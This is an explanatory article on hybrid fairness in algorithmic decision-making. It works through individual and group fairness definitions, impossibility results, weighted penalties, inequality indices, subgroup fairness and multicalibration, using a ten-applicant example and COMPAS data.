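# Hybrid fairness: meeting individual and group fairness requirements at the same time

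## What do individual fairness and group fairness each require?

Hybrid fairness means meeting several fairness requirements at once, mainly individual fairness and group fairness, when an institution decides who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the respects relevant to the decision receive similar outcomes. Group fairness requires that a chosen statistic, such as the acceptance rate or an error rate, be equal across groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Most of the literature comes from machine learning, where a program learns from past cases to score or classify new ones, but neither idea began there. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) links individual fairness to Aristotle's view of justice as consistency, and researchers in educational testing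 were already defining group criteria in the 1960s.

Individual fairness and group fairness can conflict even with only ten applicants. Suppose that five people from group A score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a test, that five from group B score 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, and that only the score matters for the decision. A cutoff of 75 treats people with the same score the same way, but it accepts 40% of A and 20% of B. The institution could instead accept the top two from each group, which makes both rates 40%. But then, of the two applicants who scored 70, only the one from B is accepted.

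Moving the cutoff does not equalise the rates unless it admits everyone or no one. Each B applicant scores ten points below a counterpart in A, so any cutoff above 40 and up to 90 admits exactly one more person from A than from B. Replacing the cutoff with another rule based only on the score helps very little. The scores 80, 70, 60 and 50 each occur once in each group, so such a rule admits the same number of people with those scores from A as from B. It can therefore equalise the rates only by admitting both the applicant with 90 and the applicant with 40, or by rejecting both.

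### Group fairness: equal rates of what?

Ŷ is the decision (1 to accept, 0 to refuse), Y is the outcome to be predicted (1 if the person would repay the loan or do the job well), and G is the person's group.

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, is the requirement that outcomes have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions this means equal acceptance rates:

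P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Y does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference to statistical parity whether the people accepted are any good. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds as a replacement. It compares like with like across the groups, the qualified with the qualified and the unqualified with the unqualified:

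P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

When y = 1, the two sides are true positive rates, the share of qualified people whom the rule accepts. When y = 0, they are false positive rates, the share of unqualified people whom it accepts. Equal opportunity, a weaker requirement from the same paper, requires the two sides to be equal only when y = 1. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

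Predictive parity turns the conditioning round. It starts from the people whom the rule accepted and asks what share of them deserved it, a quantity that statisticians call the positive predictive value:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

This is the definition in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of risk scores for criminal defendants. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that some authors also require the matching equality among the people refused. The survey by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, has Y and Ŷ the wrong way round in its formula for predictive parity, which makes it the formula for equal opportunity. Its formula for equalised odds averages the two gaps with their signs, so a gap of +10 points in true positive rates and one of −10 points in false positive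 rates average to zero.

The ten applicants show how much these requirements differ. Suppose that everyone who scored 70 or more would do well and nobody else would. The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the property being predicted, is then 60% in A and 40% in B. Each cell gives the figure for A, then for B.

| Rule | Acceptance rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
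|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 75 | 40%, 20% | 67%, 50% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Top two of each group | 40%, 40% | 67%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Cutoff of 65 | 60%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Cutoff of 55 | 80%, 60% | 100%, 100% | 50%, 33% | 75%, 67% |

The cutoff of 65 makes no mistakes but still fails statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues criticised parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. The cutoff of 55 satisfies equal opportunity but not equalised odds, because it admits half of A's unqualified applicants and only a third of B's.

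These mismatches follow from arithmetic, which Chouldechova put in one line. If p is a group's base rate, the false positive rate equals

p/(1 − p) × (1 − positive predictive value)/(positive predictive value) × true positive rate

Two groups with the same positive predictive value but different base rates cannot also have the same true and false positive rates, unless the rule produces no false positives or no true positives. One example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct,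 and the difference in base rates made this more or less unavoidable. Group fairness is therefore a family of requirements, and choosing one usually means giving up another.

### Individual fairness: how similar, and how close?

The modern statement of individual fairness comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). The paper begins with a similarity metric, a rule that gives each pair of people x and y a distance d(x, y) measuring how different they are for the decision at hand. The distance is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero between a person and themselves. The metric depends on the task, since two people who are similar as borrowers may be quite different as surgeons. Deciding who sets the metric is a large practical problem.

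The decision rule M then gives each person a probability for each possible outcome, so it may involve chance. Dwork and colleagues require that for every pair

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, with the simplest choice of D, that is just the difference between two people's chances of acceptance. Mathematicians know this as a Lipschitz condition. In its general form the outcomes may differ by at most a fixed multiple K of the distance between the people.

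This condition requires more than giving the same answer to the same score. For the ten applicants, we can define the distance between two people as the difference in their scores divided by 50, so that applicants scoring 90 and 40 are at distance 1 and those ten points apart are at distance 0.2. A cutoff of 75 breaks the condition with K = 1, because the applicant scoring 80 is certain to get in and the one scoring 70 is certain not to, so their chances differ by 1, which is five times the distance between them. A rule that raises the chance of acceptance steadily with the score can satisfy it, for instance by accepting each person with probability (score − 40)/50. The applicant scoring 90 is then certain to get in, the one scoring 70 has a 60% chance and the one scoring 40 has none.

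Individual fairness must hold for every pair of people, so a single unfair pair violates it. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) therefore describes it as a worst-case property, and group fairness as an average-case one. An auditor can estimate an acceptance rate from a decent sample, but cannot use a sample to prove that every pair is treated fairly.

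A looser version sets two thresholds. Under (ε, δ) individual fairness, people closer than ε must receive outcomes closer than δ:

if d(x, y) < ε, then D(M(x), M(y)) < δ

The difference looks technical, but it matters a good deal for combining the two families, as Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, point out. Under the Lipschitz condition two people at distance zero must get exactly the same treatment, however large K is. Under the looser version they may get slightly different treatment, provided that the difference stays below δ. With δ = 0.15, an institution could give A's 70 a 55% chance and B's 70 a 65% chance. That leaves a little room to correct for group membership, and the Lipschitz condition leaves none. (The label is not standard. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) uses it for a Lipschitz condition with slack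 ε that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.)

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a related requirement in causal terms. Under counterfactual fairness, the prediction for a person must have the same distribution as it would have had if that person had belonged to a different group and everything that group membership causes had changed accordingly.

### Why equal rates are not enough

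Statistical parity constrains how many people a rule accepts from each group, but not which ones. Of the ten applicants, an institution could accept those who scored 90 and 80 from group A and those who scored 50 and 40 from group B. Both acceptance rates would be 40%, so parity would hold exactly. But the institution would wrong some applicants, including the best in group B, the group that parity was meant to protect.

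Dwork and colleagues used cases like this to argue for individual fairness. In one, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that it can later cite their poor results as a reason to stop considering the group. They also mention a milder variant that apparently occurs in hiring, where firms under audit make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest.

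Carelessness can have the same effect as malice. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but selects carefully in only one, perhaps because it has far more data on that group. The people hired from the other group then perform worse, which gives that group a bad record. The chapter compares this with the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives and then replace them with white men when results stay poor.

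Dwork and colleagues also consider a case in which the most talented students in a minority culture go into science and engineering, while those in the majority go into finance. An organisation that wants the most talented people, but knows only the majority's habits, may select for economics in both groups. It then selects from both groups at equal rates but picks the wrong members of the minority.

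Parity for a whole group also doesn't guarantee parity for its subgroups. For example, an applicant pool might have equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men. A rule that accepts all the black men and white women, and nobody else, would accept 50% of each race and each sex but reject every black woman. Binns lists this failure to account for combinations of groups among the existing criticisms of group measures.

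Equalised odds addresses part of this problem. Accepting B's 50 and 40 instead of its 80 and 70 gives B a true positive rate of zero, which the measure detects. But the measure depends on Y, and the recorded Y may itself result from unfair treatment. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a record with no arrest may only mean that the person was not caught. Equalising error rates against such records does not correct the uneven policing that produced them.

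### Why consistency is not enough

The rule that accepts each applicant with probability (score − 40)/50 satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair, so no one can point to a similar applicant who got markedly better odds. Yet the average chance of acceptance is 60% in group A and 40% in group B, because the groups' scores differ. Dwork and colleagues proved a limit on how large such a gap can be, which depends on how far apart the groups are under the metric, but the condition does not require the gap to be zero.

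The gap between groups may be fair if the scores are, but the fairness of the scores is often in doubt. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer cannot observe how aggressively people drive, but it knows that aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, although they drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that prices by colour treats all owners of red cars alike and charges that race more on average. Colour is a poor measure of aggressive driving, and its errors correlate with race, so pricing consistently by colour carries those errors into the premiums. Leaving race out of the formula causes the harm here. In a linear model, adding race as an input lets the insurer separate taste in cars from aggression, which removes the unfair surcharge.

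Even an accurate metric can also leave a group exposed. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which a minority S makes up 10%. A metric that tracks credit scores splits people into two distant clusters, and the low cluster contains 90% of S but only 10% of the majority. It seems defensible for a lender to show each cluster a different loan advertisement, with better terms for the high cluster. But the Lipschitz condition limits only how differently the lender treats people who are close together, so a lender hostile to S could show the low cluster an openly offensive advertisement instead. This would drive away most of S and few of the majority, while still treating similar people identically. Statistical parity would prevent this, but with nearly all of S in one cluster, adding parity to the full Lipschitz condition pushes the lender towards showing everybody the same mix of advertisements,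 regardless of who can repay.

The similarity metric that individual fairness requires is also harder to get than an acceptance rate, which takes only counting. Dwork and colleagues called getting the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and Binns thinks this difficulty has held back the use of individual fairness in practice.

### Where a correction can go

Engineers can intervene at three stages to make a model meet any of these requirements. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by reweighting it or by transforming the features so that they carry less information about group membership. In-processing changes the training, usually by adding a penalty for unfairness to the quantity that training minimises. Post-processing changes the trained model's outputs without changing the model, as the institution did when it kept the ten scores unchanged and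 took the top two from each group.

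## What is hybrid fairness, and in what forms can it be stated?

Researchers use the term "hybrid fairness" broadly to mean satisfying any combination of fairness requirements at once, even if all of them concern groups, and narrowly to mean satisfying both individual and group fairness.

### Two senses of one term

*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) uses "hybrid" in two senses. Its hybrid measures compare groups defined by combinations of protected attributes, such as black men and white women. Its hybrid methods include some that pursue individual and group fairness together. Binns had classed measures of the first kind as group fairness, because they still compare groups, however finely they divide people.

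The broad sense comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Recommendation*, a survey of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, products or jobs. They cite Wan and colleagues for dividing fairness definitions into group, individual and hybrid, and they define hybrid fairness as the aim of meeting more than one requirement at once. Their own example is a recommender that has to be fair both to its users and to the items it recommends, which does not combine individual and group fairness.

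*Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 150 papers and found that most dealt with group fairness, fewer with individual fairness, and very few with both. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) cites these two surveys for the notion of hybrid fairness, but uses it in the narrow sense of combining individual and group fairness. It applies the notion to the advice that rejected applicants get on how to obtain a different decision.

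Benítez-Peña and colleagues also use the narrow sense. In their literature search, they found many papers that mention both kinds of fairness in the introduction but never combine them in the method. They discarded those and kept sixteen works.

### Both requirements as hard constraints

Hybrid fairness can be stated in four main ways, which differ in how they handle conflicts between the individual and group requirements. In the formulas below, M(x) is the chance that rule M accepts person x, gap(M) is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates, and L(M) is the loss, a measure of how bad the rule's mistakes are overall.

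The strictest form makes both requirements conditions that every acceptable rule must meet:

minimise L(M) subject to gap(M) = 0 and |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ K × d(x, y) for every pair x, y

Any rule that passes is fair in both ways, at least by the chosen statistic and similarity metric, but the rules that pass may all be useless.

Sometimes a rule that meets both requirements is easy to find. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives an example in which six people apply for a loan. Three have a protected attribute and three do not, and two people in each group have a quality that is essential for the loan. The lender accepts two people from each group, so statistical parity holds. But in one group it accepts the person without the quality and refuses someone who has it, which violates individual fairness. The lender could meet both requirements by accepting exactly the four people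 with the quality, because the two groups contain the same mix of people.

The ten applicants are harder, because A's scores run from 90 down to 50 and B's from 80 down to 40. Suppose that there are four places. If the distance between two people depends only on their scores, people with the same score must have the same chance. Only the top score of 90 and the bottom score of 40 can then create a gap between the groups:

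gap(M) = (M(90) − M(40)) / 5

where M(90) is the chance of the applicant who scored 90. For the gap to be zero, the best applicant and the worst must have the same chance. If a higher score may never lower anyone's chance, everybody in between must have that chance too. The only rule left is a lottery in which all ten applicants have a 40% chance, and the institution might as well not have held the test.

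### One as a constraint, the other as the goal

An institution can instead decide which requirement must hold, and then get as close to the other as possible. If group fairness must hold, the problem is

minimise U(M) subject to gap(M) = 0

where U(M) is some measure of how differently the rule treats similar people. If individual fairness must hold, it is

minimise gap(M) subject to |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ K × d(x, y) for every pair x, y

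In practice the institution also needs some limit on the loss, since otherwise a lottery would solve both problems perfectly. This form guarantees only the requirement in the constraint. The other requirement is met only as far as the constraint and the limit on the loss allow, which may be very little.

Wan and colleagues describe a ranking method that puts group fairness first. Let S be the set of rankings that satisfy the group constraints, and let V(r, x) be the benefit that person x gets from ranking r. The method looks for the ranking r in S that makes

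min over x of V(r, x)

as large as possible. In other words, it makes the worst-off person as well off as the group constraints allow. The method can do better still by drawing lots among the permitted rankings.

The same idea applies to the ten applicants. Suppose, as before, that the five people who scored 70 or more would do well, and that the institution regards these five as similar and gives all four places to them. Parity then requires two places for each group. In B, the applicants with 80 and 70 are certain to get in. In A, three people compete for two places, and if the institution takes the top two, the applicant with 70 has no chance. If it draws lots among the three, each has a 67% chance, and no rule that respects parity can raise the lowest chance above that. Without parity, the institution could draw lots among all five. Each would then have an 80% chance, but the acceptance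 rates would be 48% in A and 32% in B.

If individual fairness comes first instead, every score has a single chance of acceptance, so the gap between the groups is again a fifth of the difference between M(90) and M(40). To make the test matter, the institution might require the highest-scoring applicant's chance to be at least 50 percentage points above the lowest-scoring applicant's. The gap between the groups then cannot fall below 10 percentage points. One rule that achieves this minimum gives a score of 90 a 65% chance and lowers the chance by 10 percentage points for each step down in score, to 15% for a score of 40. The groups' acceptance rates are then 45% and 35%.

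The mathematics does not determine which requirement should come first. If parity comes first, the three strong applicants in A are worse off, because each has a one-in-three risk of losing a place while equally good applicants in B are certain of theirs. If individual fairness comes first, group B is worse off, because its members get in less often. Someone who thinks that B's lower scores result from an injustice will probably want parity first, and someone who thinks that each applicant has a personal claim to equal treatment will want individual fairness first. Researchers who choose a constraint are therefore taking a side in a moral disagreement, but they rarely say which side or why. Deldjoo and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed did not make clear what moral claim lay behind their fairness goal, or who was making it.

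### A weighted sum

The most common approach among the methods that Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed is to train a model with penalties for both kinds of unfairness:

minimise L(M) + λ_G × Φ(M) + λ_I × Ψ(M)

Here Φ(M) is a penalty for differences between groups, Ψ(M) is a penalty for treating similar people differently, and the weights λ_G and λ_I set how much each penalty counts. This form is popular because it has a solution even when no useful rule satisfies both requirements, and because developers can change the weights to trace out part of the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions in which no aim can be improved without worsening another.

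But a weighted sum guarantees neither requirement, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there is no limit on places and the institution accepts everyone who scored 70 or more, except that with probability t it rejects the applicant from A who scored 70. It then makes t mistakes on average, since this applicant would have done well. It accepts an average of 3 − t people from A and 2 from B, a difference of 1 − t, and the acceptance chances of the two applicants who scored 70 differ by t. Let the penalties be the squares of these two differences, with weights λ_G = 2 and λ_I = 1. The total to minimise is t + 2(1 − t)² + t².

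| Chance of rejecting A's 70 | Expected mistakes | Weighted group penalty | Weighted individual penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The total is lowest at t = 0.5, where the acceptance rates are 50% and 40%, which violates parity. A's 70 also has half the chance of acceptance of B's 70, which violates individual fairness. So the best solution by this formula breaks both requirements, although rules on either side of it satisfy one of them.

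Heavier weights do not solve the problem. For any λ_G above 0.5, the best value of t is (2λ_G − 1)/(2λ_G + 2λ_I), which lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the institution multiplies both weights by 100, the best t only moves from 0.5 to about 0.67. A penalty discourages unfairness but does not forbid it, so some unfairness remains wherever removing it would increase the total. Wan and colleagues describe a penalty as a soft constraint, one that is preferred but not required.

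Another weakness is that penalties for individual unfairness usually add up the differences over many pairs of people, whereas individual fairness has to hold for every pair. If one pair in a thousand gets opposite decisions, the average rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, so a model can have a very low penalty and still treat some people very unfairly.

Mendez and Kampik define a similar combination for scores from 0 (unfair) to 1 (fair). The institution gives each fairness measure a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average. With two yes-or-no measures and equal weights, an outcome that satisfies only group fairness or only individual fairness scores 0.5, so the score doesn't show which requirement failed.

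Choosing the weights sets the same moral priority as choosing the constraint, but less visibly. A weight's effect also depends on units, so it changes if the group penalty counts percentage points instead of people. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on how to choose such settings or how to align them with legal or institutional requirements.

### Individual fairness only within each group

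The remaining form keeps group fairness as a hard constraint and limits the comparison of individuals to people in the same group:

gap(M) = 0 and |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ K × d(x, y) for every pair x, y in the same group

Roughly, Li and colleagues explain that if we put similar people into the same group, individual fairness concerns how people fare within a group, while group fairness concerns how the groups compare overall. They conclude that neither includes the other.

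For the ten applicants, the institution can satisfy this form by accepting people in A with probability (score − 50)/50 and people in B with probability (score − 40)/50. In both groups, the chances are 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%, from the highest score to the lowest. The acceptance rate is 40% in each group, and the rule fills four places on average. Within each group, it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 1 and, unlike the lottery, gives higher scorers a better chance. However, an applicant who scores 70 has a 40% chance in A and a 60% chance in B.

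Using a separate cutoff for each group, which Benítez-Peña and colleagues list as a post-processing method, works similarly. People in the same group with equal scores get the same decision, but near the cutoffs, people who are very similar except for their group get different decisions.

Those are often the pairs that people have in mind when they ask for individual fairness. To explain unfair treatment of individuals, Wan and colleagues describe a man and a woman with the same occupation, education and working hours. A model predicts a high salary for one and a low salary for the other. The within-group form guarantees consistency within each group, but it never compares these two people, so it would not reveal the discrimination.

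The within-group form can satisfy individual fairness in full. Suppose that the test understates the ability of everyone in B by ten points. A 60 in B then reflects the same ability as a 70 in A, and the rule above gives both a 40% chance. Once we correct the scores, the rule satisfies the full Lipschitz condition for every pair, across groups as well as within them. The within-group form can therefore be either a compromise or individual fairness with a better metric, depending on what the scores mean in each group.

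### When group requirements exclude one another

Hybrid fairness in the broad sense can be impossible even without an individual fairness requirement. Li and colleagues warn that some fairness requirements contradict each other. Chouldechova's formula, which ties a group's false positive rate to its base rate, gives a clear example.

An example with two groups of 1,000 people shows the effect. Their base rates are 0.5 and 0.2, and the rule has a true positive rate (TPR) and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 in both groups. In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people are qualified and the rule accepts 400 of them. These 400 must make up 80% of everyone accepted, so the rule also accepts 100 of the group's 500 unqualified people, which gives a false positive rate of 0.20. In the other group, 200 people are qualified, and the rule accepts 160 of them and 40 unqualified people.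 This group has 800 unqualified people, so its false positive rate is 0.05.

An unqualified person from the first group is thus four times as likely to be accepted as one from the second, although the rule is equally reliable for both groups and accepts the same share of qualified people from each. The institution could raise the second group's false positive rate to match the first group's 0.20 by accepting 160 unqualified people there instead of 40. Then only half of the people accepted from the second group would be qualified, and predictive parity would fail.

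When PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, the ratio of the false positive rates equals the ratio of the groups' odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate. For the COMPAS defendants in Broward County that ratio is about 1.6, so even a score with equal PPV and TPR in both groups would have produced a sizeable gap in false positive rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They required that a score of 30% mean a 30% risk in every group. They also required that the average score among people who have the predicted property be the same in every group, and that the average score among people who lack it be the same in every group. All three requirements can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

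Statistical parity and equalised odds also clash. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. If both error rates are the same in groups A and B, the difference between their acceptance rates is

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

When base rates differ, this is zero only if TPR equals FPR, meaning the rule accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often. An institution that insists on both requirements is again left with a rule that selects no better than a lottery.

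## Can a single measure cover both individuals and groups?

A weighted sum combines two separate penalties, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. Some researchers have instead looked for a single measure that covers both individuals and groups by construction. Others have looked for requirements between the individual and group levels, which protect people better but need more data or computation.

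### Unfairness as unequal benefit

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed a family of measures that economists use for income inequality. In place of income they put the benefit b that a person gets from a decision:

b = prediction − truth + 1

Prediction and truth are each 1 or 0. People who get the decision they deserve have a benefit of 1. A deserving person whom the rule refuses has 0, and an undeserving person whom it accepts has 2. For n people with mean benefit μ, the generalised entropy index, with its parameter α set to 2, is

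(1/2n) × Σ [(b/μ)² − 1]

This measure equals half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of their mean. It is zero when everyone has the same benefit, and it falls whenever some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order.

The index splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the value the index would have if each person received their group's average benefit. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. The table compares two rules for two groups of four people.

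| Rule | Benefits in A | Benefits in B | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| Y | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.389 | 0.389 |

Rule X makes one mistake, refusing a deserving person in B. The mean benefit is 7/8 and the squared benefits add up to 7, so the total is (7/(7/8)² − 8)/16, or 0.071. Rule Y refuses three deserving people and accepts an undeserving one. Both groups have a mean benefit of 0.75, so the between-group part is zero, but the total is more than five times as high as under X. An auditor who looked only at the gap between groups would choose Y, even though it is the worse rule.

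Speicher and colleagues tested the index on COMPAS data for 5,786 defendants and on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict which of 44,434 people earn more than $50,000 a year. As they varied the share of people that each model accepted, the total index for one standard model on the COMPAS data peaked at nearly 0.6, while the part between groups defined by sex and race peaked at 0.01. The between-group part is small partly because a few group averages cannot reflect much of the variation among thousands of people. Its share grew when the researchers combined sex, race and age to form more groups. These figures come from samples, and *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) analyses how far the index in a sample can differ from its value in the whole population.

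They then applied an existing method that narrows the gap in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they set it to narrow the gap further, inequality among the white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality also rose over part of the range. This was one method on one dataset, but it shows that reducing a gap between groups can make individuals' benefits more unequal overall.

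### Is equal benefit the same as similar treatment?

A rule can get a perfect score on the index and still fail both the individual and group fairness requirements. The cutoff of 65 makes no mistakes on the ten applicants, so everyone has a benefit of 1 and the index is zero. But this rule fails statistical parity, and it breaks the Lipschitz condition with K = 1 because it accepts everyone who scored 70 and refuses everyone who scored 60.

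A group's average benefit equals 1 + acceptance rate − base rate, so the between-group part is zero whenever acceptance rate minus base rate is the same for both groups. False positives can also cancel false negatives within a group, as happened in group B under rule Y.

As a measure of individual fairness, the index depends on how each person turns out, which nobody knows at the time of the decision. Suppose two borrowers look identical to a bank, but one will repay and the other will not. If the bank lends to both, their benefits are 1 and 2, and if it refuses both, they are 0 and 1. The benefits are unequal either way, so the index is above zero, indicating unfairness, even though the bank treated the borrowers identically.

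Speicher and colleagues consider it an advantage that their index accounts for merit. They object that under Dwork and colleagues' definition, releasing every defendant before trial is fair, whatever the defendants deserve. But an example in their appendix shows that accepting everyone can also get the best score on their index. Suppose that 10% of a population deserves acceptance and nothing distinguishes these people from the rest. Refusing everyone is the wrong decision for 10% of people and gives an index of 0.056. Accepting everyone is wrong for 90% but gives 0.012, the lowest value any rule can reach here. The variance in benefit is the same in both cases, but accepting everyone raises the mean benefit, and the index divides the variance by the square of the mean.

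For the same reason, the index depends on the numbers chosen for the benefits. Adding 1 to every benefit would lower rule Y's index from 0.389 to 0.071 without changing any decisions. Relative comparisons are still useful, though. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which writes many group criteria as one family of error rates, compares groups by ratios because differences can hide disproportionate harm when rates are low. For example, error rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but the first group suffers errors twice as often.

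The index also works with other definitions of benefit. To capture statistical parity, Speicher and colleagues give everyone accepted a benefit of 1 and everyone refused a benefit of 0. The between-group part is then zero exactly when acceptance rates are equal. But the total depends only on the overall acceptance rate, a, and equals ½ × (1/a − 1). With four places for ten applicants, it is 0.75 whether the institution picks the four best applicants or the four worst. Closing the gap between groups without changing the overall acceptance rate therefore only moves inequality from between the groups to within them.

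### Changing only the protected attribute

In *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination* (2023, revised for a 2026 conference), Bian proposed a combined measure called "discriminative risk", which needs neither true outcomes nor a similarity metric. The auditor changes each person's protected attributes, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. Discriminative risk is the share of people whose prediction changes. Each comparison tests individual fairness, and Bian regards the average over the population as the group side of the measure.

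However, averaging individual tests does not produce a group requirement, and the resulting measure can favour a rule that fails parity. A cutoff of 75 for all ten applicants fails parity but has a discriminative risk of zero, because only the score matters. Taking the top two from each group meets parity exactly, but it amounts to a cutoff of 75 in A and 65 in B. Switching groups would reverse the decision for both applicants who scored 70, so the risk is 20%.

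Bian accepts that a model with zero risk may still be unfair, but holds that any positive risk shows discrimination. The car insurer described by Kusner and colleagues is a counterexample. Adding race to its formula removed an unfair surcharge, even though two owners of red cars could then pay different prices because of their race.

In Bian's experiments, discriminative risk tracked the change in accuracy after swapping protected attributes more closely than three group measures did. This is weak evidence for the measure, because it counts changed predictions, and accuracy can change only if predictions change.

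Bian's mathematical result concerns ensembles, in which several models vote. If the vote is 70% to 30% to accept a person, changing that person's group can reverse the outcome only if at least 20% of the votes switch. Bian uses this to bound the ensemble's risk in terms of its members' risks and the voting margins, but the bound is weak when margins are narrow.

### Subgroup fairness

Another approach applies the familiar group statistics to many more groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that accepts all the black men and white women, and nobody else. If qualified people are equally common in all four subgroups, this rule satisfies both statistical parity and equal opportunity for each race and each sex.

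To rule out such cases, Kearns and colleagues define a large collection of subgroups and require, for every subgroup g in it,

(share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

For women as a whole, the left side is 0.5 × 0 = 0. For black women it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the rule fails unless γ is very lenient. A parallel version of the rule compares false positive rates.

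The guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. With γ = 0.01, the acceptance rate of a group that makes up half the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth, the limit is 10 points, and for one that makes up 1%, there is effectively no limit. Some allowance of this kind is unavoidable, because an auditor cannot estimate a rate reliably from a few people.

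With d yes-or-no attributes there are about 2^d subgroups, but the data needed grows only in proportion to d. Finding the worst-treated subgroup among so many is harder. If a subgroup has an unusual acceptance rate, knowing who belongs to it helps to predict the decisions, so an auditor can search for one by trying to predict decisions from protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance even if no rule fits perfectly. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm solves this problem in every case, even for subgroups defined by simple combinations of attributes.

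Ordinary learning methods can often make a classifier fair to many subgroups at once. Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which one program trains a classifier, another looks for the subgroup it treats worst, and the first must then take that subgroup into account. On a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, this approximately equalised false positive rates across all subgroups defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of the attributes, and the classifiers remained useful. By contrast, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which standard corrections often met the requirement for each attribute alone but left substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

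### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) took a similar approach to predicted probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the outcome occurs for 30% of the people given a 30% prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also required this of risk scores. But a predictor can be calibrated without distinguishing between people at all. Suppose that half of a community would repay a loan with probability 80% and the other half with probability 20%. A lender that predicts 50% for everyone is calibrated for the community, but it disadvantages the more reliable borrowers by understating their chance of repaying.

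Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated, to within an error α, for every group in a large collection C. The collection might contain every sufficiently large group that can be defined by a few conditions. If some combination of job and savings identifies the reliable borrowers, the lender can no longer give them the community's average.

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets. With 100 yes-or-no features, combinations of four conditions define about 63 million sets, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 18. But the running time of the basic algorithm is proportional to the number of sets itself, and much faster methods are possible only if weak agnostic learning is easy for the collection. The proven bound on the number of examples also contains a factor of 1/α^5.5, where α is the permitted error, so halving α multiplies the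 bound by about 45.

Multicalibration reduces accuracy very little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a multicalibrated predictor can come within 6α of the mean squared error of the best predictor in any chosen class.

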